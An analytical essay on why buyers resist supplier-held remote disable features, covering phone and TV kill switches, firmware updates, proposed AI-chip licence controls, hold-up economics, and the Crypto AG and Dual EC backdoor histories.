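# Buyer resistance to remote disable features in technology products, and what it implies for shutting down deployed AI

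## How a supplier can disable a product it has sold

A remote disable feature lets someone stop all or part of a product from working without being near it. Phones, televisions, games consoles and office software all have such features, and buyers regard them very differently from case to case. TechTarget's *What is a kill switch and how does it work?* explains that the owner of a stolen phone can send an instruction that makes it useless to the thief. The buyer controls that feature, whereas buyers of the American F-35 fighter jet fear that the seller could disable it. In March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid to Ukraine, newspapers in several European countries asked whether it could also disable the jets it had sold to its allies, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

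The two examples differ in who the switch holder is, that is, the person, company or government able to disable the product. The question of who holds the switch now arises with artificial intelligence too. Researchers have proposed licence checks inside the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from customers at any time. There is a longer record of how buyers respond to this kind of power over older products.

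### The technical routes

The most direct way to disable a product is to send it a command over a network. Samsung builds this function, called TV Block, into its televisions, and used it after looters took sets from a company warehouse in South Africa in July 2021. Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021) reports that a stolen set works until its user connects it to the internet, when Samsung's server recognises the serial number and disables all the television's functions. A user can avoid this by never connecting the set, but then has no streaming or apps.

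Whether cutting a product's connection disables it depends on what the product does when no message arrives. Cloudflare, a network-security company, lets business customers disconnect its client software on all their computers at once, using a server that the customer runs. According to Cloudflare's *External Emergency Disconnect*, the software changes state only when it receives a valid instruction, so it stays as it is if it cannot reach the server. A running product with this design would keep running if its connection were cut.

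An expiring licence or token reverses that default, so the product stops unless the licence or token is renewed. MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations, works like this on many campuses. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *MATLAB License Renewal Notice* (2026) tells users of recent versions to sign out and sign in again online, while staff give classroom machines a new licence file. The product therefore needs contact with the supplier only at renewal, and a file can replace the online connection. Blocking that connection does not keep the product running, because the licence still expires.

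*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a stricter version for AI chips. A regulator would issue a cryptographically signed licence that names one chip by its device ID and sets how much computation it may do. The chip would count its computation and halt once it had exceeded this allowance. On starting up, and whenever the allowance ran out, it would search its memory for an unused licence, check that the ID matched its own and verify the regulator's signature.

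Expiry can also disable a product by accident. In March 2018 Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality company, let a security certificate lapse, and its Rift headsets stopped launching software for most of a day, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018). Sophos reported that the lapse also blocked the company's usual way of sending out a fix. TechRadar's *Oculus Rift VR headsets everywhere get bricked for a silly reason* reported that some owners got around the problem by setting their computer's clock to a date before the expiry. Changing the clock would not work on a chip whose expiry depends on how much work it has done rather than on the date.

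Manufacturers can also remove a function through a signed update. Firmware is the software built into a device to run its hardware, and many devices accept new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, which an owner cannot forge. Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update to the PlayStation 3 would end owners' ability to install a second operating system, and gave security as the reason. Owners who declined the update lost access to the PlayStation Network, to games and Blu-ray discs that required the new version, and to copyright-protected videos stored on a media server. Sony's lawyers later called the update voluntary, and Techdirt's *Sony Settlement Gives PS3 Owners $9 After Company Made Console Less Useful* treats that description with some scorn. An update needs a connection only during the transfer. The buyer can usually refuse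 it, but loses more by refusing as new games and services come to require the later version.

An update can add any of the other routes to a product that was sold without them, so an inspection that finds no switch is valid only until the next update. Echelon's exercise bikes once shared ride data with other companies' apps and needed nothing more from the owner. Techdirt's *Exercise Bike Company Yanks Features Away From Purchased Bikes Via Firmware Update* describes new firmware that required an internet connection and a paid app. According to *Echelon Adds Jailbreak Detection to Safeguard Fitness Equipment from Unauthorized App Use* (Navarro, 2025), Echelon's explanation was that an outside developer's application had bypassed its system to reach the machines. The chip-licensing proposal would ideally use a firmware update to bring its scheme to chips already sold.

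Firmware may also contain a rule about where or how the product can run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that report their location, so that someone could deactivate those that turn up in export-controlled countries, and limits on how many chips an owner can link together. A location rule needs a trustworthy position reading, which normally requires contact with the outside, while a limit on linked chips could work without it. In either case, the buyer's main defence is to tamper with the hardware. The paper lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

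Part of this is already commercial practice. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, announced wider export-control checks. Cloud companies outside the United States will have to prove where their Nvidia data-centre chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Proving where a chip is does not disable it. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from the same month, Sharma points out that the data a chip reports about itself cannot shut it down unless a controller acts on them. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted to disabling a deployed chip over an export violation.

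Part pairing takes effect when a part is replaced. The manufacturer gives a component an electronic identity, and the product's controller compares it with the identity on record. A replacement that the controller does not recognise works badly or not at all until someone with the manufacturer's software registers it. The controller can reject a part without a connection, though registration often requires one. An owner can postpone the problem by keeping the original part working, or can try to bypass the check. Sealed components create a similar dependence without an electronic check. TWZ notes that many of the F-35's sealed components must go back to designated facilities for maintenance.

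Finally, a supplier can withdraw a service that the product needs. Mondaq's *Fighting The Software Kill Switch Under California Law* explains that when a business's software runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can suspend access or block log-ins, and the business may have to stop work before any court rules on the dispute. This method depends on a continuing connection, which the customer needs to receive the service. The customer has no technical way to block the withdrawal and can only prepare a substitute or take legal action. Suppliers can cut off all access to a hosted AI model this way because it runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner, but the method is largely ineffective against an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

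### Kill switch, backdoor and support dependence

In public argument, people tend to call all of these routes kill switches. Strictly, a kill switch is a remote disable feature deliberately built in to stop the whole product. Everyday usage is looser, and TechTarget also applies the term to a factory's emergency stop button and to anti-piracy mechanisms. TV Block fits the strict definition, but Sony's update does not because the console could still play games.

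A backdoor is an undisclosed way into a product that bypasses its normal access controls. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) give an invented example involving sudo, a tool that lets one user of a Unix computer run commands as another. An attacker adds a few lines that make sudo accept one fixed password, regardless of the real one, and anyone who knows it gains full control of any machine running the altered version. That includes the power to shut the machine down, so a backdoor can serve as a kill switch. It can also be used for spying, in which case the intruder wants the product to keep running.

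Ruling out a backdoor is hard. Buyers often receive firmware only in machine-readable form, and Kokkonis and colleagues observe that a proper audit takes an expert so long that buyers often skip it. Their own tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and flags any that cause unusual requests to the operating system. It found all 17 backdoors in a test collection, taking an hour and a half on average. The only rival tool they could get to work found 4. However, 10 of the 17 backdoors were artificial, and a person still has to check the behaviour the tool flags. Finding a backdoor also doesn't show that it was deliberate, since a developer may have forgotten to remove a login used for debugging.

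Support dependence means that a product becomes useless when the supplier withholds updates, parts, data or keys, even though it has no kill switch. The F-35 shows that this dependence can exist even when officials honestly deny that there is a kill switch. "There is no kill switch," the Pentagon's F-35 office said on 18 March 2025, in a statement that appears in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. TWZ and UK Defence Journal found no evidence to contradict this, but both added that the aircraft relies on American-managed software, logistics and mission data. TWZ judged that cutting off support would make a fleet unusable fairly soon, if not immediately. The jets need a great deal of support even in peacetime. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the share of time they could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44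 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2025.

The denial of a kill switch may well be true, but the buyer still depends on the supplier's continuing support, and no engineer can remove that dependence by taking a part out of the aircraft. Losing support differs from a kill switch mainly in how quickly it takes effect. A buyer with spare parts can keep some jets flying while it negotiates or looks for alternatives, whereas a kill switch would leave no time for either. A buyer would therefore learn more by asking a supplier how long, and how well, the product would keep working without the supplier's help than by asking whether it has a kill switch.

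### Four questions to ask of every case

The security writer Bruce Schneier anticipated much of this in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008). He asked who would have the authority to limit a person's devices, what would prevent abuse of that authority, and whether the owner could override it. Four similar questions can be used to compare very different products.

| Case | Who holds the switch? | Did the buyer know? | What triggers it? | Can the buyer undo it? |
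|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's lock on a stolen phone | The owner | Yes | The owner's instruction | Yes |
| Samsung TV Block | Samsung | Often not | A listed serial number coming online | Only through Samsung, with proof of purchase |
| PlayStation 3 update | Sony | Not at purchase; Sony gave a few days' notice | Sony's decision, on stated security grounds | The buyer could refuse it, at a cost |
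| Oculus certificate | Nobody intended a switch | No | A date | Some users could, by changing the clock |
| Proposed AI chip licence | The regulator that signs licences | Depends on disclosure | An exhausted allowance | Only with a new licence |

The power to disable a product may lie with the supplier's government. *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* (Lew and Xue) reports that two universities in Harbin lost access to MATLAB in 2020, although the vendor had no dispute with them, after the US Department of Commerce put them on its "entity list", which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell who holds the power. Ukrainian officials said in October 2026 that Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, had stopped working for terminals moving faster than about 160 kilometres per hour, which hampered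 interceptor drones. The commentary *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly?* (Boserup) says that Ukraine saw normal service return on 24 October and that President Zelensky reported the limit back in force on 12 November. News organisations gave conflicting accounts of who had authorised the limit.

Buyers vary in how much they know about a disable feature. Samsung spoke openly about TV Block after the looting, but Tom's Guide's *Samsung using little-known ‘kill switch’ to brick stolen TVs* suggests that many people had not heard of it before then. Triggers also vary in how much they leave to the holder's discretion. A lockout is a disablement that ends when a condition is met, such as a payment or a password, and the buyer can usually foresee both the cause and the remedy. The suspension clauses that Mondaq lists cover grounds ranging from non-payment, which is easy to verify, to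 "security risk", which the vendor can interpret broadly. A right to have a disablement reversed is worth less than the power to reverse it, since an owner whose television Samsung has blocked by mistake must send documents and wait.

### What a refusal to buy can show

Each kind of evidence on how buyers react to remote disable features has a different weakness. A leaked document may prove that a supplier had covert access without showing how customers would have responded if they had known. A technical inspection establishes what a product could do when it was inspected, but reveals little about why it was designed that way. Court records contain sworn testimony, but they cover only disputes that someone chose to bring, and many of those end in a settlement, as Sony's PlayStation case did, for $3.75 million in the revised agreement that Tassin (2017) describes. Survey respondents face no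 consequences for their answers. Field experiments come closest to isolating the effect of a disable feature, because researchers can vary it and hold the rest of the offer constant, but researchers cannot run them on products such as fighter jets.

For large purchases, the only evidence left is the decisions themselves, and the motive for refusing to buy is seldom observable. In December 2025 the White House approved the H200, an Nvidia AI chip, for sale in China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting, reports that China had largely refused delivery and that some 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong after Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Fear of remote disablement could explain the refusal, but so could a wish to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers, dislike of a sales arrangement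 that included a 25 percent American tariff, or fear that the chips might report on their users. Motives are also unclear in the case of the F-35. Two allies said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their fighter purchases, and Breaking Defense (2025) linked the news to wider tensions with Washington.

A buyer's stated reasons do not settle whether it fears remote disablement. A government that wants to protect its own industry has a strong incentive to cite security, and one that does fear a disable switch may keep quiet about how exposed it is. Fear of spying and fear of disablement are especially hard to tell apart, because a connection that can receive commands can usually send data too.

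Purchases are ambiguous evidence too. Someone who bought a Samsung television in 2019 without having heard of TV Block did not accept the feature by buying the set. Other buyers know they depend on the supplier but see no way around it. The Swiss defence ministry, defending its choice of the F-35, conceded that full independence would require developing such systems entirely in Switzerland, which it considered unrealistic. A buyer's motive is easier to infer when little changes except the disable feature, as when a buyer turns down a product and then buys it at the same price after the supplier has handed over the keys.

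## The economic theory of supplier-held switches

A refusal to buy is easier to interpret with a theory of when a remote disable feature harms the buyer. Economists developed most of that theory in the 1970s and 1980s to explain contracts between companies. They studied a similar problem, in which one party invests in a relationship and then stands to lose heavily if the other walks away.

### Hold-up

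Hold-up means using a buyer's dependence after the sale to extract better terms. The classic account, *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), starts with a case in which the buyer exploits the supplier's dependence instead. The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the investment costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so once the press is in place, the publisher can insist on paying little more than that. The publisher then captures almost $2,000 a day that the owner needed to recover the investment. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) later described this danger as the potential for "hold-up".

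The press owner can also exploit the newspaper, and Klein and his co-authors thought this might be the more realistic case. A newspaper that cannot quickly find another press suffers badly if its printer stops work, so the press owner can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. A threat to remove the press is credible even though it is illegal and a court might forbid it, because the newspaper loses money while it waits for the ruling. A supplier with a remote disable feature can make the same threat and carry it out without removing the equipment.

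The longer a buyer can wait, the less it has to fear from its supplier. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. A book can come out a little later, and a press anywhere in the United States can print it.

A buyer that foresees hold-up will pay less for the product or not buy it at all. If it does buy, it may keep standby equipment and larger stocks, and avoid investments that would make it more dependent on the supplier. All of this costs money even if the supplier never makes a threat.

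In the 1978 analysis, a supplier behaves well when the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier earns $10 million a year more from a customer than it could earn elsewhere, expects this to continue indefinitely, and discounts future income at 10 percent a year. That extra income is worth $100 million today, so the supplier would not cheat to gain $80 million but would to gain $150 million. If the customer would have to pay too much to make good behaviour worthwhile, the two do not trade. The arrangement also fails if both sides know when the relationship will end, because the supplier has no future profits to lose at the last sale. It can also fail if the gain from cheating turns out to be larger than the customer expected, as it might in a war or a trade dispute.

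The remaining remedy is for one party to own both sides of the relationship. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised machinery. According to Klein and his co-authors, this protected Fisher but left General Motors exposed. Demand for closed bodies rose sharply, the agreed price of cost plus 17.6 percent came to look excessive, and Fisher refused to build its plants beside General Motors' own. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. A country that buys fighter jets could similarly build its own, but the Swiss defence ministry considered this unrealistic.

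### Hostages and second suppliers

A credible commitment is a promise that is believable because the one who gives it cannot break it or would lose by breaking it. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasts it with a credible threat. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments, but a commitment safeguards a relationship, while a threat is one side's attempt to gain an advantage.

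Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, shows how a buyer can get a lower price by giving the seller a hostage, meaning something the buyer will lose if it backs out. In his model, a producer must invest in special equipment before the buyer knows whether it will want the product. Suppose the equipment costs 10, making the product costs another 30, and the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the producer must charge 50 to break even on average, and the buyer will take delivery half the time. If the buyer forfeits 10 to the producer on cancelling, the price falls to 40. The buyer's average gain, after forfeits, rises from 12.5 to 14.5, and the producer still breaks even.

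A lockout on a product sold on credit works in much the same way. The borrower lets the lender disable something valuable if payments stop, and may get cheaper credit in return, which is a reason to want the switch.

The producer may, however, contrive a breach to keep the hostage. Williamson illustrates this with a king who loves two daughters equally and must offer one as a hostage. He should offer the ugly one, because the other side has less reason to keep her. A solar panel under lockout has some of the same advantage. The household loses its electricity, but the lender gains nothing from an idle panel, so it has little reason to lock out a paying customer unless it can charge for unlocking.

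For a fighter jet or a tractor, the supplier needs to assure the buyer. A supplier can easily promise never to use a switch, and breaking that promise would damage only its reputation. Giving the buyer the only set of keys would make the promise impossible to break, provided that the supplier has no other route into the product. A large deposit with a third party, forfeited if the supplier broke the promise, would make breaking it expensive.

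The supplier can also help a competitor enter the market, which is called second-sourcing. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a monopolist whose customers must spend money on setup before they can use its product. The monopolist can raise its price once they have done so, and customers who expect this are reluctant to start. If setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to later competition, but if they are small, it can typically do as well without the commitment.

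*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) models a contract that can fix price but not quality, so buyers have only a single supplier's word that quality will stay high. Here too, licensing rivals can make the promise believable, because the suppliers must then compete on quality. The additional demand can outweigh higher production costs. Shepard drew some features of the model from the semiconductor industry.

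Neither model deals with switches, but withholding service is an extreme form of poor quality, and charging to restore it is an extreme form of raising the price. The argument therefore applies to switches too, provided the second supplier can keep the product running without the first. A rival that makes spare parts offers little protection if only the original supplier can sign the firmware. The prospect of competition from a second source also reduces the original supplier's future profit, as *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* points out.

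### When a government controls the supplier

Concern for future sales restrains a company much more than it restrains the company's government. A second supplier subject to the same American export rules would not have helped the Harbin universities that lost MATLAB.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments acquire this power. Companies build central hubs because large networks are efficient and profitable. New users join the largest hub, until leaving it becomes very difficult. A government with authority over the hub can then use it for purposes its builders never intended. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the resulting condition as an actor's ability to exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

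The history of SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, shows how hard such dependence is to avoid. In the 1970s the bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system. Other American and European banks worried about depending on it, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks had escaped dependence on a competitor, but they had created a hub that the United States and its allies, acting together, could use to cut off other states.

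Farrell and Newman call the power to deny access to a hub the chokepoint effect, and the power to gather information from it the panopticon effect. A government may have one without the other. To use either, it needs authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. They judged in 2019 that the United States could collect information from internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut off other countries. A buyer therefore has to consider the laws of the supplier's country as well as the supplier's own record.

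Some international relations scholars are less worried. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that dependence tends to be mutual and that its imbalances should shrink as networks develop. Nye added that states are less inclined to attack others when doing so would also harm themselves. Farrell and Newman reply that the important networks have become more centralised. They use two case studies, of financial messaging and the internet, to check whether their argument is plausible. The cases show that governments can use hubs for coercion, but not how often a typical buyer should expect it.

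### A condition for acceptance

A simple inequality brings these ideas together. It is a simplification of the theories above and does not come from any one of them. A buyer accepts a product with a remote disable feature if

**b + d ≥ qL + r**

- *b* is the switch's benefit to the buyer, such as protection from theft or a lower price.
- *d* is the product's advantage over the best rival without a switch, leaving out any discount already in *b*.
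- *q* is the chance of an unwanted disablement.
- *L* is the buyer's loss if that happens.
- *r* is the value of the concessions that the threat alone can extract.

All the terms except *q* are amounts of money over the same period. The left side is what the buyer gains by choosing this product over the rival, and the right side is what the buyer expects the switch to cost. If every rival also has a switch, or there is no rival, *d* is the advantage of having the product over going without it, and may be very large.

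The concessions need a separate term because a switch holder can profit from a threat without acting on it. If buyers always give in, there will be no disablements to record, even though the concessions may be large. A lack of recorded disablements is therefore weak evidence that a switch does its buyers no harm.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Purchase | b | d | q | L | r | b + d | qL + r | Decision |
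|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar kit on credit, in dollars | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 15 | Accept |
| Tractor at harvest, in dollars | 300 | 2,500 | 0.08 | 30,000 | 600 | 2,800 | 3,000 | Reject |
| Fighter fleet, in millions of dollars | 0 | 1,500 | 0.03 | 60,000 | 200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | Reject |

The household buys the solar kit mainly because the lockout makes credit cheaper. It would buy the kit even if a lockout were certain, since the right side would then be only $55. The farmer narrowly rejects the tractor because he could lose much of a crop if it stopped at harvest. If a stoppage cost only $1,000, as it might in winter, the right side would fall to $680 and the farmer would buy.

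The calculation for the fighter fleet needs more care because the chance of disablement varies over time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious crisis during the fleet's life. Without a crisis, grounding the jets would cost the buyer $1 billion, but the supplier would never do it. In a crisis, grounding them would cost the buyer $60 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that the supplier would do it. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × $60 billion, or $1.8 billion.

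Multiplying the average chance of disablement, 3 percent, by the average cost of being grounded, $6.9 billion, gives an expected loss of only about $0.2 billion, at which the buyer would accept the jets. But this calculation leaves out the covariance between the chance and the cost, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Here the covariance adds almost $1.6 billion to the expected loss. *L* must therefore be the loss in the circumstances in which disablement is likely, which can be far greater than the loss on an ordinary day.

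There are good reasons to expect a shutdown to be more likely when it would do the buyer more harm. A switch holder who wants concessions has most leverage when the buyer can least manage without the product, and a government that opposes a war has most reason to ground the jets it supplied once the war begins. The same pattern can arise without malice. A tractor that locks itself after a fault is most likely to do so at harvest, when it is working hardest, and a borrower is most likely to miss a payment, and risk a shutdown, when money is already short.

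The opposite relationship is also possible. An owner who locks a stolen phone has already lost the use of it, and so loses little more by disabling it. A supplier may be least willing to ground a customer's jets when the customer is at war with an enemy they share.

### Predictions

The condition implies that resistance should rise with rivalry between the buyer and the switch holder, because rivalry increases both the chance that the holder will disable the product and the concessions it might demand. Purchasing decisions will probably fit this prediction, but they will be weak evidence for it, since fear of spying and protectionism would lead to the same refusals.

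Resistance should fall when the buyer holds the switch. The switch still provides its benefit, but the supplier can no longer threaten hold-up, and *q* falls to the chance of a mistake or a stolen password. If a foreign buyer drops its objection once it has the keys, protectionism is a poor explanation for the objection, because the product is still an import. Fear of spying is harder to rule out, because the same keys may also control what data leave the product.

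A switch that lowers the price should also meet less resistance. Researchers can test this by varying the terms of a loan, as they have done with solar kits. A switch that saves the supplier money without lowering the buyer's price adds nothing to *b*.

Finally, buyers with no good substitute should accept switches they would otherwise refuse. They may still resent the terms and try to improve them by stockpiling parts, going to court (as farmers have over tractor locks) or paying to develop a rival product. If they accept a switch only because they have no alternative, they should leave once a rival product is good enough to justify the cost of changing over.

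### What the model omits

The condition assumes that the buyer knows about the switch and can estimate *q*. A buyer cannot estimate *q* for a backdoor it has never heard of, and even for a known feature in a fighter jet, there may be no useful record of past disablements. The condition also treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a certain loss of the same expected size. A government that might lose a war will often pay extra to avoid that chance, so it may reject a product that passes the test. Finally, the condition assumes a single decision-maker, but a ministry may choose a jet for its price while the air force worries about keeping it in service.

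The most important omission may be resentment at losing control of something one owns. An owner may object that a manufacturer has no right to interfere with a tractor after selling it, even if it is unlikely to do so. Such a person might turn down a discount on a machine with a lock that nobody would ever use, even though *q* and *r* were both zero. Satisfying this buyer would require removing the lock rather than lowering the risk of disablement.

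## Documents that proved covert supplier access, from Crypto AG to Dual EC

Documents have revealed a few backdoors that customers had only suspected or had not suspected at all. These backdoors let outsiders read messages, and there is no evidence that a supplier used one to disable a product. The cases matter here because the companies denied the allegations, and buyers have to decide how much to trust Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a kill switch.

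### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based in the Swiss canton of Zug, made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* reconstructs the purchase from the two agencies' internal papers. The owners held bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, and inquiries about the owners led only to a law firm in Liechtenstein.

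The backdoor in Crypto AG's machines was a weakness in the encryption method, which someone who knew of it could exploit with enough computing power. With one exception, the machines did not transmit their secret keys. An algorithm that the company released in 1981 could withstand an advanced attack by someone who already had part of the original text, but the Americans could still break it. By about 1980 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, could read 96 percent of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines that the agencies had influenced. It could read only about 7 percent of those from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside the agencies' control.

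Swissinfo's *Government calls for swift decision on Crypto export licences* puts Crypto AG's customers at more than 100 countries, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* puts them at over sixty. Some customers, including Sweden and Switzerland, received secure machines. The military dictatorships of Operation Condor, which hunted down opponents across South America in the 1970s, did not know that the CIA owned their supplier, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020).

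According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, Crypto AG's former head of research went to the federal police in 1977. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office proposed testing a suspect machine but did not obtain one until 1982, when it got one from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. Its only finding was that the circuitry did not match the description in the user manual.

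The allegation became public because of Hans Bühler, one of the company's leading salesmen, whom Iran arrested in March 1992 and held for nine months. According to Crypto Museum, the charges included spying and bribery, but the Iranians never mentioned rigged machines, which suggests that they had not discovered the weakness. The CIA later concluded that they had probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. The BND secretly paid the whole $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half. Crypto AG then dismissed Bühler, who told the press that its machines had backdoors.

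In 1994 the Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with Crypto AG. Only two could describe any tampering, and the police ended their inquiry in 1995 without learning who owned the firm. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who owned it since autumn 1993, but told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. In 1997 the police sent Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising their fruitless investigation. The Argentine or Egyptian foreign ministry could hardly have expected to discover more than the Swiss police had.

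### Why customers kept buying

Argentina had good reason to suspect its Crypto AG machines after it lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. The company sent its chief mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, who was secretly working with the intelligence agencies. He told the Argentines that the Americans had broken only an outdated speech scrambler and that the main Crypto machine was unbreakable. The Buenos Aires Times' *CIA was able to read Argentina's encrypted messages during Malvinas War* quotes the CIA's history of the operation: "The Argentines swallowed hard but kept buying". Widman's explanation was persuasive because Argentina did use analogue scramblers, and they were insecure.

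Chile also complained, and threatened to buy from Datotek, an American company. Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence, and he was confident of this because the NSA would block the licence. He also offered Chile a better algorithm made only for it, and Chile remained a customer.

Changing supplier might not have protected a buyer. Crypto Museum, relying on BND sources, names more than a dozen other manufacturers under the influence of Western intelligence, including Siemens, Philips and Motorola, and only two that were not. Egypt eventually moved to an Austrian company that the BND also controlled, though it is unclear whether the BND could weaken that company's machines. Turkey rejected a Siemens machine that it probably thought insecure and wanted a Philips model instead. The NSA, Philips and Dutch intelligence supplied a modified Siemens machine that looked like the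 Philips model.

A buyer that suspects every supplier has no reason to leave its current one. A customer that doubted Crypto AG could give up encryption, accept similar doubts about a competitor, or build its own machines, which required mathematicians many governments lacked. Iraq built its own, and Crypto AG lost most of its business there. By the late 1980s more governments were doing the same, and in 1987 the company failed to make a profit for the first time. A recession and, later, cheap encryption software also hurt the company, so its decline is weak evidence that customers were punishing it.

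Crypto AG also stayed in business for more than two decades after the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's role in detail in December 1995. Its chief executive dismissed the claims as "pure invention". According to Swissinfo, Switzerland approved exports of encryption machines worth 19.5 million Swiss francs to Bahrain after protests began there in 2011, and further large sales to Morocco and Jordan in 2013. Those totals may include sales by other Swiss manufacturers, but at least some governments still trusted Swiss encryption.

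The German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television made the proof public in February 2020, when they reported on the CIA's internal history. The GPDel obtained a copy and had no doubt it was authentic, although it found errors about Switzerland. Swiss intelligence files that officials found in a former wartime bunker independently supported the main claims.

By then Crypto AG had little business left for customers to boycott. It had sold its product range to a new company, Crypto International, in 2018 and gone into liquidation. In June 2020 the Swiss government postponed a decision on the new company's export applications, and two weeks later a newspaper reported that the company was laying off 83 of its 85 staff. The Federal Administrative Court's *Crypto Affair* (2020) reports that the company's appeal failed that December. The government told officials to process the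 applications only after prosecutors had suspended their criminal case. The layoffs are therefore weak evidence of how customers reacted, because the company could not freely sell to them.

The GPDel believed that Switzerland had never received weak machines, partly because Swiss authorities could test the equipment and influence its design. It concluded that the federal government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers, since such checks were possible only with companies that developed and made their products in Switzerland.

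### How Dual EC could expose its own state

The second case involves a published standard, a random number generator called Dual EC DRBG that NIST, the American standards agency, approved in 2006. Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Computers usually produce the numbers with a generator, which starts from a secret number called its state and repeatedly calculates an output and a new state.

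Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a very large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point *Q* to itself *k* times gives *kQ*. A computer can calculate *kQ* quickly, but on a suitable curve nobody knows a practical way to recover *k* from *Q* and *kQ*. The standard supplied two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. With a state *s*, the generator does the following:

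1. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and keeps the x-coordinate as its next state.

Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. That person can use the output to find the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. Since *d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*, the result contains the generator's next state. They can then predict all later outputs until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

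A small example uses the points that satisfy *y² = x³ + 2x + 2*, where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Let *Q* be (5, 1) and *d* be 3, so *P* = *dQ* = (10, 6). If the secret state is 2, the generator calculates 2*Q* = (6, 3) and outputs 6. It then calculates 2*P* = (16, 13), so its next state is 16. An attacker who sees the 6 can find (6, 3) from the curve's equation and multiply it by 3 to get (16, 13). This reveals the new state, 16, and lets the attacker predict the next output, 10. The equation also gives a second point with the x-coordinate 6, but tripling that point leads to the same state.

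The real generator leaves out 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and use a little more output to find the right one, which an ordinary computer can do. No known method can find *d* from the real *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated one point from the other.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not know *d* for the official pair of points, so they tested the attack with a point of their own and found that it worked with 32 bytes of output. They did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. The designers could have removed the suspicion by deriving the points from a public procedure that left them no choice. Even a buyer who inspected the source code, as some vendors now allow at inspection centres, would have found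 only a correct implementation of an American standard.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption. The reports linked the programme to Dual EC. That month NIST advised against using the generator, which it later removed from the standard. Reuters reported in December that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

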